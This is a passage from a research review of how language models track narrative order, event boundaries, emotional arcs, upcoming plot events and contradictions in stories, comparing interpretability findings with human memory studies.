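The comparison with people is weaker. The readers had finished the book days or weeks earlier, while the models still had every token in the key-value cache. The two groups could reach the same accuracy for different reasons, and they may not have found the same pairs difficult. We also don't know how people would do on the shuffled text, because the researchers considered it infeasible to have enough people read a whole shuffled novel.

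### A position on a line

If the models don't use the plot, they must have some record of where each passage was in the text. Pink and colleagues looked for this record in the values that attention heads copy from one token to another. They began with a list of 60,000 random English nouns, which has no plot, and divided it into 1,200 passages of 50 words.

For each attention head, they averaged the value vectors over each passage, which gave 1,200 vectors r(1), r(2) and so on. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. If w is that direction, each passage gets a single number:

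z(i) = r(i) · w

In some heads, sorting the passages by this number puts them roughly in the order in which they appeared. The model has therefore recorded how far into the text each passage was, and one dimension is enough to read it. A measure called Kendall's τ shows how good the order is:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect order gives 1, and a random one gives about 0.

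The researchers applied the same directions they had found with the nouns to five other texts: a transcript of a debate in the British House of Commons, cut to 100,000 tokens, and the four shuffled versions of the novel. The directions still recovered the order. The researchers also identified the same heads when they trained a linear probe to predict position instead of using principal component analysis.

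Many heads store this time code while the model reads. When the model processes the question, which quotes the two passages again, one head stands out in each model (head 11 in layer 8 of the smaller model and head 21 in layer 14 of the larger one). A head could show a time code then without having fetched it, because an earlier layer might have written the code into the residual stream, where every later head can read it. Pink and colleagues therefore looked for heads in which the same direction orders both the values stored during reading and the information that arrives with the question. The same two heads came out far ahead of all the others.

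Their attention patterns are consistent with this. While processing a quoted passage, the smaller model's head puts 64 percent of its attention on the place in the novel where that passage first appeared, and the larger model's head puts 39 percent there.

The likely sequence is therefore:

1. As the model reads the novel, it stores a rough position in the values at every token.
2. When the question quotes a passage, the head finds the original and copies its position to the tokens of the quotation.
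3. Later layers compare the positions of the two passages and produce "A" or "B".

The evidence for the first two steps is good, but the experiments do not show how the model makes the comparison. As with the lookbacks, the model does some preparation while it reads and fetches what it needs only when a question arrives. The question quotes the passages word for word, which makes them easy to find. A question such as "Did Poirot meet the doctor before the murder?" would give the head much less to match.

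An imprecise code would explain why distance helps. Suppose that each position the model retrieves is off by a random amount, with a typical error of σ words. For two passages Δ words apart, the chance of getting the order right is then

P(correct) = Φ(Δ / (√2 · σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 70 percent at a distance of 20,000 words would imply a typical error of about 27,000 words, nearly half the novel. The stored code may well be sharper than that, since the model could also lose precision when it compares the positions. Either way, these models would be little use for deciding which of two events in the same chapter came first. The positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists was blurred too.

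### Removing and amplifying the code

To find out whether the models use the time code, Pink and colleagues removed it from the output of the head they had identified. If o is the head's output at one token of a quoted passage and w has length 1, the new output is

o′ = o + (α − 1)(o · w)w

Setting α to 0 removes the part of the output that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged, while setting α above 1 makes that part larger. The researchers made this change only at the tokens of the two quoted passages, so it didn't affect how the model processed the novel itself.

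Removing the code lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 percent in both models, bringing it close to chance. A test of every attention head in the smaller model, which removed each head's own time direction, found only one head that was necessary for good accuracy. A test of 180 heads in the larger model gave a similar result, but removing the time direction from some of the other heads improved accuracy, so those heads seem to interfere with the task. Multiplying the code by 1.75 in the smaller model raised its accuracy by up to 9 percent.

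Such a small part of a model rarely matters this much, and it is rarer still for such a finding to come from an intervention on an entire novel. Swapping the codes of the two passages would be an even more direct test, and should reverse the model's answer.

Smaller experiments suggest that the mechanism extends beyond two Llama models and beyond pairs of passages. The researchers again found one head well ahead of the rest in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also asked Llama-3.1-8B to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order, which for the four passages equals (1 + τ)/2.

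| Model and task | Length of text | Intact | Without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, two passages | 8,000 tokens | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two passages | 8,000 tokens | 65% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four passages | 500 words | 82% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four passages | 25,000 words | 66% | 56% |

In the last two rows, the head matters more in the longer text. In a text of a few hundred words, the model apparently has other ways to recover the order, so an experiment on short stories could have missed this head or underestimated its importance.

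The model must learn the time code during training, because a model with random weights had very little of it. It probably does so by using the fact that tokens further into a text have more tokens before them to attend to. The code does not seem to come from the position encoding that every Llama model uses. That encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which lets a head take the distance between two tokens into account, but it does not change the values, where the time code is found. When Pink and colleagues switched the rotation off and ran the model on random tokens, the code became stronger, and its direction in the main head stayed similar (a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical). They did not test whether the model could still answer the questions without the rotation, because switching it off disrupts the model's output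 too much.

### Finding the right passage but losing its date

Several systems let a model use a book without attending to the whole text at once, but order is one of the first things they lose. One of them, EM-LLM, is modelled on human episodic memory. It processes a text through a small window and cuts it into episodes wherever the next token is surprising. Each layer then retrieves a limited number of past episodes that resemble the current text, instead of attending to everything that came before.

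Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025), in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*, gave EM-LLM the same test on *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They built it on Llama-3.1-8B with a context window of 4,096 tokens, and it could retrieve up to 4,096 more from past episodes. When excerpts were short enough to fit mostly inside the window, EM-LLM did about as well as the version with ordinary attention. Over the whole novel, it did no better than guessing, even when it had retrieved the right episodes. The version with ordinary attention therefore behaved more like the human readers than EM-LLM did, although EM-LLM is designed to imitate human memory.

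At the time, the researchers suspected that EM-LLM lacked the position information that the rotation provides across a whole text. The later finding that the time code survives without the rotation makes this less convincing. EM-LLM may instead never form a useful time code because no token attends to everything before it, so the model has no way to track how far into the book it is. Nobody has yet looked for the time code inside EM-LLM.

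Ordinary search has the same weakness. In the 2024 experiments, models that received two passages from a search engine, with the most similar one first, got between 55 and 67 percent of the pairs right. When the search found the correct passages and presented them in the order of the book, Llama-3-8B got about 90 percent. Further training on the books did not help. The passages alone do not show their order, so a system that reads a novel through searches or notes has to record it.

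### Neighbours in a list

Temporal context theory grew out of experiments in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. Psychologists call this the contiguity effect. According to the theory, nearby words share much of their context, so recalling one helps people recall the others. People favor later words because each word, once it appears, becomes part of the context for the words after it but not for those before it.

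Transformers have components called induction heads that do something similar. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "light cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "table" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) shows that these heads are similar in structure to the context maintenance and retrieval model, a later version of temporal context theory. The memory model uses a word to retrieve the context in which it occurred, then uses that context to retrieve the next word. In one type of induction circuit, a first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a second head uses that position to find the token that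 followed.

The researchers then fitted the memory model to the attention of individual heads in twelve language models reading repeated sequences of random tokens. For the strongest induction heads, the mean squared error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. When the researchers removed the tenth of heads that best matched the memory model, most of the language models they tested became worse at using earlier text to predict later words in natural passages of at least 512 tokens. Removing random heads usually did less damage.

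Ji-An and colleagues caution that other heads may compensate for the ones they removed, and that the removed heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory. The memory model also differs in structure from a transformer, since it updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the positions in a text in parallel.

The models' predictions resemble human recall less than the attention of these heads suggests. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models and tracked how the contiguity effect developed. The induction heads' attention faded gradually over the next few tokens but showed no similar gradual decline over the preceding ones. The models tended simply to continue the list in order, and this tendency vanished when the researchers removed the induction heads.

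Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models. They gave each model a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list and measured how likely the model thought each of the other words was to come next. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out associations between words, such as "blue" and "sky". The table shows the probability that the instruction-tuned models gave to the word that came right after the repeated word in the list. If a model spread its probability evenly over the 500 words, each would get 0.2 percent.

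| Model | One induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.30% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

Removing induction heads substantially reduced the probability in three of the models, whereas removing random heads increased it. Llama had almost no preference for the next word to begin with, so removing the heads could not reduce it much. Llama can still repeat lists when given examples. After Bajaj and colleagues showed it lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, it gave the correct next letter in new lists 98 percent of the time. That fell to 28 percent without 50 of its induction heads, compared with 90 percent without 50 random heads. These heads seem to have much effect on Llama's output only when the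 context calls for repeating the list.

People who recall a word become more likely to recall several of its neighbours, on both sides. In these models the increase is mostly limited to the next word, which looks more like copying than returning to a moment in the past. Induction heads also do little to help order two distant passages. They can supply what came next, but a model using them to get from chapter 3 to chapter 20 would have to reproduce everything in between. The head that Pink and colleagues found instead attends to the passage itself and retrieves its position in the whole text.

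### The flashback problem

The time code records where a passage is in the text, which often differs from when its events happen in the story. In the letter story, "He had written it a week earlier" comes last, so the code would place it after Ben moves the letter. That matches the order of the sentences but not the order of the events. Detective novels depend on this difference, because the detective waits until the final chapters to explain a murder that happened near the beginning of the story or before it.

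The experiment shows that the code tracks the order of the text rather than time in the story. The researchers found it in a list of nouns, where nothing happens, and when they shuffled the novel, it followed the new order. A representation of story time would not have appeared in the list or followed the shuffled order. The test covers only text order, so a model can get every pair right without understanding when anything happened.

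People rely on both the order of events in a story and the order in which they are told, and often more on the story order. In *Causal and Chronological Relationships Predict Memory Organization for Nonlinear Narratives* (2024), Antony, Lozano and colleagues had people watch *Memento*, which tells much of its story backwards, and then describe it. In moving from one scene to the next, people followed causes and story order more than viewing order, even when the researchers asked for the scenes in the order of the film. Viewing order still had a small effect, so both explanations of how people judge order seem partly right.

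People may begin sorting events into chronological order while they are still watching a film. Nautilus reported in *Your Brain Wants a Linear Story* (2023) on a study in which 20 people watched *(500) Days of Summer*, a romantic comedy that jumps back and forth in time, in a brain scanner. Some brain areas had similar activity during scenes that are close together chronologically, however far apart they are in the film. But this film makes sorting easy because it shows the number of the day at each jump. People can also work out when an event happened without having stored its time. *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time about unknown narratives* presents evidence that people build a timeline of an unfamiliar story from what they remember of the order of its events, and can use it to place an event.

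A language model could in principle do the same when a question requires it. It would have to retrieve the sentence about the writing, use "had written" and "a week earlier" to place the event, and ignore where the sentence appeared. It is unclear whether a model could do this in a novel, because models did about as well on Hamilton and colleagues' elapsed-time task without the text as with it.

Writers also often mark a flashback with a single "had" and then return to the simple past. A story about Alisha, who is arranging flowers at home, continues, "it had been a terrible day for her. She overslept, missed her bus". A reader knows that she missed the bus that morning, before she started on the flowers. The words "missed her bus" don't show this, so a model has to carry the shift in time forward from the previous sentence.

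### Was Ben moving the letter, or did he move it?

Alisha's story comes from a study of a different signal of time, grammatical aspect, which shows whether a sentence presents an action as finished or still going on. If Ben moved the letter to his coat, the letter is in the coat, but if he was moving it there when the phone rang, it may still be in his hand. A model that misses this distinction will get the letter's location wrong as well as the time.

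In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, on 16 short stories that linguists had written for experiments with people. One of the stories is about 100 words long. Each story has two versions, which differ only in whether one action is finished ("Lena ran down the stairs") or in progress ("Lena was running down the stairs"). The models then judged a phrase such as "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs". The researchers used 30 versions of each prompt to make sure the results did not depend on the wording of the instructions.

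| Action in the story | Phrase to judge | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | Lena downstairs | true | 88% | 88% |
| Finished | Lena not downstairs | false | 89% | 93% |
| In progress | Lena downstairs | false | 35% | 61% |
| In progress | Lena not downstairs | true | 18% | 71% |

The models did about as well as people when the action was finished. When it was in progress, they mostly answered as if it were finished. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers left out the surrounding story, so the story was not the cause. De Langis and colleagues think the models rely too much on the typical case, in which a story reports an action like running downstairs as complete. People also made many mistakes on sentences about actions in progress, perhaps because someone who was running down the stairs a moment ago has probably reached the bottom.

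The same stories also tested whether an unfinished action stays relevant. Alisha's partner Rob either washed the dishes or was washing them. The story ends several sentences later with "Suddenly there was a loud noise." If Rob was still washing up, he is a likely cause. Both people and models blamed the washing-up more often when it was unfinished, though most of the models did so much less often than people. The larger models came closer to the human rate. When the washing-up was finished, people still blamed it about a third of the time, but the models hardly ever did.

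In another task, the models had to complete a partial word that could come from the sentence about Rob. They chose the matching word less often at the end of the story than straight after the sentence, and whether Rob had finished affected their choice less by then. The researchers take this as a sign that models lose track of an unfinished event as a story goes on. But word choice only indirectly measures what a model has stored, and the models made some use of "was washing" when they needed it to answer the question about the noise.

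These models are two years old, and the percentages in the table are averages that include some small models, so current models may well do better. The study also measured only the models' answers. To find out whether a model represents an action as unfinished, researchers would need to patch the vectors from "moved" into "was moving" and then ask the model where the letter is.

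## Do models represent events and plots as units?

"Moved" and "was moving" differ in whether one action is over. Readers also judge when a larger event, made up of several actions, is over. In the letter story, most would probably treat Anna hiding the letter and leaving the house as one event and Ben taking the letter as another, with an event boundary between them. A model could answer questions about every sentence of a story without grouping the sentences into events.

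### How people divide a story into events

The best-known explanation is event segmentation theory, which Gozukara, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review in *The Metastable Mind*. According to this theory, people constantly predict what will happen next, using a mental model of the current event. In a restaurant, for example, they expect a menu. When the predictions start to fail, people take the event to be over and update their model. A rival proposal is that people take an event to be over when they notice a new context or task. This can happen without any prediction failing. For example, the end of a meal is entirely predictable once someone has asked for the bill.

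Events also contain smaller events. For example, preparing breakfast includes brewing coffee, which includes boiling water. Similarly, brain recordings show patterns of activity that stay stable for a while and then change quickly, and these patterns last longer in higher-order regions of the cortex.

Event boundaries seem to matter for memory because the brain appears to store much of an event around the time it ends. People who place these boundaries where most others do tend to recall more, according to research cited by Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) in *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*. This is only a correlation, and people who pay closer attention may do better at both.

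### Asking a model to mark the boundaries

Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) compared where people and GPT-3 placed the boundaries between events in a story (*Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*). The people had listened to three recorded stories and pressed a key whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. The researchers counted the moments when many people pressed as the consensus boundaries. They gave GPT-3 the transcripts, told it that an event is "an ongoing coherent situation", and asked it to copy the text word for word, starting a new line at each boundary.

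| Story | Words | People | Events by consensus | Events by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pieman* | 1,137 | 205 | 19 and 20 (two rounds) | 23 |
| *Tunnel Under the World* | 4,418 | 10 | 30 | 139 |
| *Monkey in the Middle* | 6,028 | 30 to 42 per quarter | 43 | 88 |

To compare two sets of boundaries, the researchers counted the sentence endings that only one of them marks:

distance = (sentence endings where the two differ) / (all sentence endings)

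For *Pieman*, the distance between GPT-3 and the consensus was about 0.25 in both rounds. In the first round, only 2.4 percent of random rearrangements came closer, so the match is probably not due to chance. GPT-3 was also closer to the consensus than individual people were on average, but this is a fairly easy standard to beat, because one listener marked 3 boundaries and another marked 86.

The match was weaker on a finer measure. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a line break correlated with the share of people who pressed the key at that point, but the correlation was at most 0.37, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variation. GPT-3 also never processed a whole long story at once. The instructions, the excerpt and the copy of the excerpt had to fit within 2,048 tokens, which left room for fewer than 1,000 tokens of story at a time.

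Panela and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and Llama 3. Twenty people read three chapters of Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*, each cut to about 1,500 words, and drew a line wherever one large event ended and another began. The researchers ran each model 20 times per chapter. When GPT-4's output had little or no randomness, the readers' boundaries matched GPT-4's better than they matched each other's. Llama 3 marked too many boundaries and matched the readers less well.

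Eleven other people then judged marks that the researchers had placed in the text, some at GPT-4's boundaries and some in the middle of its events. They were confident that the boundaries were real, but their average rating for the marks in the middle of events was close to zero, so they did not reliably reject those. GPT-4 may also have relied on the author's paragraph breaks, which the readers' copies lacked, if it encountered the published book in training.

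The same study used GPT-4's boundaries to score people's memory. After each chapter, the readers retold it aloud. GPT-4 divided both the chapter and the retelling into events, and a second model converted each event into a vector. The score for an event i in the chapter was its similarity to the closest event j in the retelling:

score(i) = max over j of similarity(chapter event i, retold event j)

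These scores correlated with human judges' ratings at 0.52 to 0.64, depending on the second model. They were also much higher than scores calculated against the wrong chapters. But Panela and colleagues did not try cutting the chapters at arbitrary points, which might have worked nearly as well, so the result supports this way of scoring recall more than it supports GPT-4's choice of boundaries.

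### From answers to activations

A model that marks event boundaries well when asked may not divide a story into events as it processes the text. The whole passage is already in the prompt, so while copying it the model can use the sentences on both sides of each full stop to decide whether to start a new line. Without the instruction, its activations might change no more at an event boundary than at any other full stop.

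Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, looked at the activations themselves. They began with a weakness of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which treat each token as if it were unrelated to the ones before it. In real text the tokens are closely related. The researchers found that up to 80 percent of the variation in an activation can be explained by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. Their own method therefore splits each activation x into two parts at right angles to each other:

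x(t) = predictable(t) + new(t)

The method uses learned attention over earlier activations to calculate the predictable part of the current token's activation. It describes the rest, which is what the current token adds, with sparse features. Lubana and colleagues report that in stories the predictable part changes slowly and separates one event from the next, which ordinary sparse autoencoders do poorly.

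This is more direct evidence than a prompted answer, because it doesn't require asking the model about events. But the method looks back over earlier tokens, so it may assemble some of the event structure itself. A new scene also usually brings new words, so a signal that follows the topic would change when the story moves from a kitchen to a train, whether or not the model treats the kitchen scene as a unit.

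### Components that respond to stories

Another approach starts with what makes a text a story. Liu and colleagues searched for story features using passages with a median length of 104 words. They defined a passage's narrativity as the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 5: agency (how prominent the characters are as people who act and feel), event sequencing (how clearly events follow one another), and world building (how vividly the text creates a place).

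The selection had two stages. A language model rated about 13,500 passages, and the researchers measured how active each attention head, neuron and sparse autoencoder feature was in each passage, averaged over its tokens. They kept every component whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity:

| Component | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 2 | 3 | 28 |
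| Neurons | 2,534 | 3,470 | 4,157 |
| Features | 695 | 2,529 | 1,211 |

They then removed the selected components and measured how much this damaged the model's predictions on 394 other passages, which people had rated for narrativity. The correlation between narrativity and damage was 0.83 to 0.86 for features, 0.65 to 0.84 for neurons, and never above 0.27 for heads.

The features also affect what models write. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama pairs of prompts such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Removing the features lowered the agency rating of the texts by 1.9 points in Gemma and 1.5 in Llama, while removing random features lowered it by 0.4 and 0.1. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories, one written with the selected features removed and the other with random features removed, without knowing which was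 which. In 78 pairs, the majority found the story with random features removed more story-like.

To test whether the three dimensions are separate inside the models, the researchers grouped the features by the rating they followed most closely and removed one group at a time. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama without its agency features gave advice on how to repair one. Without its event features, it wrote about a boy who has a flat tire and wants to ride, but the plot didn't develop. The average ratings showed a less clear separation than these examples. Removing the agency features lowered the rating for event sequencing more than removing the event features did, and removing the world-building features had no specific effect on world building.

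The best evidence that these features do more than set a style comes from a test in which the model must choose the right ending for a four-sentence story. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in English by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did in Gemma, and by 6.4 points more in Llama. On school science questions, removing them lowered accuracy no more than removing random features did. Choosing an ending requires some grasp of what has happened, but a four-sentence story has very little plot to organise.

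### Why so many of the features concern punctuation

Liu and colleagues do not test why so many of the selected features have labels about punctuation, but their selection method may explain it. Suppose a feature has an activity of 5 at every full stop and 0 everywhere else. Its average activity is 0.2 in an essay with one full stop per 25 tokens, and 0.5 in a story with short sentences and dialogue that has one per 10 tokens. The feature responds only to full stops in both texts, but the higher average in the story makes it appear to respond to narrative. Removing it could also do more damage to the story, where it is active more often, so it could pass the second test too.

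The other possibility is that models use punctuation marks to hold information about the text so far. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder in which each feature has its own timescale. Fast features tend to be active at nouns. Slow features tend to be active at punctuation and conjunctions, and their labels suggest broad topics. A feature that carries information about a whole passage could therefore be labelled "punctuation" merely because it is most active at full stops. Comparing a feature's activity per full stop in stories and essays would distinguish the two explanations. The activity should be the same in both if the feature only detects punctuation, and higher in stories if it carries information about the narrative.

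*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* has a similar problem. It tested whether a linear probe could identify time, space, causality and character from BERT's embeddings, using 5,088 labelled tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*. BERT, an older model, processed the text in segments of at most 512 tokens. The probe labelled 94 percent of the tokens correctly, compared with 47 percent for a probe on random vectors. But 70 percent of the tokens belonged to none of the four categories, so labelling every token "other" would have been 70 percent accurate.

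The results for causality are even weaker evidence. Only 25 tokens had this label, and 17 of them were "for" or "therefore". Random vectors are a poor control here because they contain no information about which word is which. BERT's input embeddings would be a better control, and the researchers suggest another that uses only parts of speech. Recognising "therefore" as a causal word also doesn't show that the model represents which event in the novel caused which.

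### The emotional arc of a story

Models do seem to follow at least one property of a story from sentence to sentence. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave Llama-3.1-8B short machine-written stories and stopped after every sentence to ask how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. They calculated each rating from the probabilities p(i) that the model gave to the possible answers:

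rating = (1/10) · Σ i · p(i), for i from 0 to 10

In one story, happiness drops when the hero falls into a hole. Sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures further down, and the mood recovers when he rescues them.

The researchers then ran the stories through the model again without asking it any questions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence. Linear probes on these activations predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model therefore already has information about the mood at the end of a sentence before anyone asks about it, as the running-state hypothesis predicts. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, describes each story in *Meandering on Manifolds* as a path across a curved surface in the space of activations.

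Steering suggests that the model uses this information. Pushing the activations towards sadness raised the ratings for sadness and anger and lowered those for happiness. How much steering one emotion affected another depended on how close the two were in the model's ratings. The emotions' arrangement closely matched how people rate emotion words by pleasantness and intensity. When steering followed a probe's direction in a single layer, later layers cancelled the change, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. A direction based on average differences between stories worked in one layer.

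It is less clear that the model accumulates the mood over a story. "He fell into a hole" is an unhappy sentence on its own, and a model that registered only the latest sentence or two might produce a similar curve. Running the probe on each sentence without the preceding story would measure how much the earlier text contributes. Bigelow and colleagues also point out that the emotions belong to the story as a whole. If Ben is delighted to have the letter and Anna is distraught, a single happiness rating can't represent both. Six ratings also hold much less information than the contents of seven boxes, which Tang and colleagues could not find at any one token.

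### What kind of event comes next?

A model that represented a plot might also have information about events it has not yet written. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested this with four open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story", and the researchers kept only stories of 500 to 4,000 tokens. GPT-6 Sol then identified 23,355 main events in the 2,000 stories, about 12 per story, and labelled each with one or more kinds of change:

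- an internal change happens within a character, as when Anna decides to hide the letter
- a social change happens between characters, as when she and Ben quarrel
- a world change affects the external situation, as when the letter moves to the coat

Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories, and a majority of them accepted 92 percent.

Linear probes took the model's activations at the end of each event and predicted the kinds of change in the next event, the one after that, and so on. Jung and colleagues scored the probes by average precision. This measure ranks all cases by how confident the probe is that they are true, calculates the share of true cases among those ranked up to and including each true case, and averages these shares. Perfect predictions score 1, and uninformative predictions score roughly the share of all cases that are true.

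The researchers also tested how much of this they could predict from the text alone. They used a separate embedding model to convert the story so far into a vector, either all at once or event by event, and trained the same kind of probe on the result.

| Model | Next event: no information | Next event: better text-only predictor | Next event: activations | How many events ahead activations beat no information |
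|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 to 9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1 to 5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1 to 4, and 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1 to 7, and 9 |

The activations reliably beat both text-only predictors only for the next event, so the last column is weak evidence that the models represent events far ahead. For later events, the probes may just be detecting what kind of story it is. A love story is likely to contain a social event four events from now, even if the activations hold no information about which one. Each model's furthest prediction also rests on only 5 to 12 stories.

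The advantage for the next event is small but harder to explain away. On average, about 340 characters separate one event from the next, so the activations must contain information about more than the next word or two. But a better text-only predictor might still match the activations. In three of the four models, embeddings of only the recent text did better than embeddings of the whole story, though not as well as the activations.

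To test whether such a direction could influence the plot, the researchers added the one that best predicted social events to OLMo's activations at every token as it wrote. They compared 100 stories per condition. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At the highest strength, the changes were 26 and 33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories with the direction added contained no events.

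The same method failed in Gemma, even though Gemma's activations predicted coming events best, so good prediction doesn't guarantee control. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, strong steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and much of the writing broke down.

Even in OLMo, the intervention acts on every token from the start, so it could make the model write more about relationships in general without changing any plan for a particular event. Information about the future can also be a by-product of predicting the current words. Jung and colleagues therefore describe their results as compatible with planning, not as proof of it. The evidence would be stronger if patching a single event boundary changed the next event.

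### When a story contradicts itself

To notice that Mary the vegetarian should not be ordering a cheeseburger, a model has to connect that sentence with an earlier fact about Mary. De Langis and colleagues, whose probes detected such contradictions in short stories, also asked the models to rate how coherent each story was on a scale from 1 to 7. They used 30 versions of the prompt:

| Model | Probe accuracy at the contradiction | Average rating, coherent stories | Average rating, contradictory stories |
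|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85% | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B's activations distinguish most of the stories, but its ratings don't distinguish them at all. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before answering, but this did not reliably help. For example, Qwen3-8B called it odd that a character does extra workouts before and after his walks, although nothing in the story contradicts this.

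The comparison somewhat favors the probe. The researchers trained it on labelled examples and applied it to the exact sentence where the contradiction occurs, whereas the model had to search the whole story without examples. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may give much better ratings. Still, the gap shows that a wrong rating doesn't prove that the model missed the contradiction.

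The probe may also be detecting surprise. De Langis and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that the model is choosing between at each token:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token))

Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for contradictions about a character in the original stories. A good plot twist would also raise perplexity without contradicting anything. This ambiguity also complicates the search for event boundaries, because in event segmentation theory failed predictions mark the end of an event. If a signal in the activations rises at a surprising sentence, researchers have to find out whether it marks a new event, a contradiction or just an unlikely choice of words.

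The models' perplexity rose more, and the probes generally did better, when an event clashed with its setting than when a character acted against an established trait. In one story with a setting clash, Tim dresses in faded jeans for a formal restaurant. People took about two seconds to read the critical sentence in both kinds of story. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge of how such scenes usually go. In Zwaan and Radvansky's terms, the models would be using a schema partly in place of a situation model.

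### Recognising a story and knowing this one

If the letter story were changed so that Ben puts the letter in the desk and leaves, and Anna moves it to her coat, the new version would be just as much a story as the original, with the same kinds of events in the same order and probably much the same mood. Liu and colleagues' features, the emotion probes and the predictions of event types should all give nearly the same results for both versions, although almost every fact about who did what has changed.

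The contradiction experiment does depend on the facts of a particular story, but a model can pass it by comparing one sentence with one earlier fact, which it can retrieve on demand. To hold the events in a structure, the model would also have to keep together the actions that make up each event and link that event to its causes and consequences. If Anna hid the letter because Ben had threatened her in it, replacing the threat with a marriage proposal inside such a model should change what it expects her to do when she finds the desk empty. None of these experiments replaces one event with another inside a model and tracks the effects through the rest of the plot.

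## Does what is inside models resemble human memory for stories?

People and language models respond to stories in similar ways in several experiments. They place many of the same event boundaries, for example, and both judge the order of two passages better when the passages are far apart. But resemblance can mean three different things:

- similar behaviour: people and models get the same things right and wrong under the same conditions
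- similar representations: a model's activations and a reader's brain activity distinguish the same things, so two scenes with similar activations also produce similar brain activity
- similar mechanism: people and models store and retrieve the story through the same steps

Different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. Suppose two people take a quiz about a story in which several objects are moved. Maria has read the story and put it away. Tom has it in front of him, but gets only a few seconds per question to find the right line. Both do worse when the story contains more objects, Maria because she mixes them up and Tom because he picks the wrong line. They could get the same score even though only Maria is remembering the story.

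A difference in scores also doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because two people with the same kind of memory can get very different scores if one can hold more in it.

### Tidying a room

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and models the same kind of quiz. In a typical story, a woman puts a key in a basket and notices a photo there. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then looks out of the window. People and models then have to say where the key is.

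The simplest stories have one object and about 20 words. The hardest ones given to people have three objects and about 55 words, and the researchers also gave models stories with four objects. The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. For half of the stories they named the object's final location, and for the other half they chose between two continuations, only one of which fitted the story. For most of the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two such continuations.

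| Who answered | Task | Effect of more complex stories |
|---|---|---|
| People | name the place | accuracy falls from 87.2% to 65.0% |
| People | choose a continuation | accuracy falls from 89.0% to 76.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | choose a continuation | accuracy falls by 18 points |
| OLMo 2 13B | choose a continuation | accuracy falls by 7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | both | accuracy stays close to 100% |

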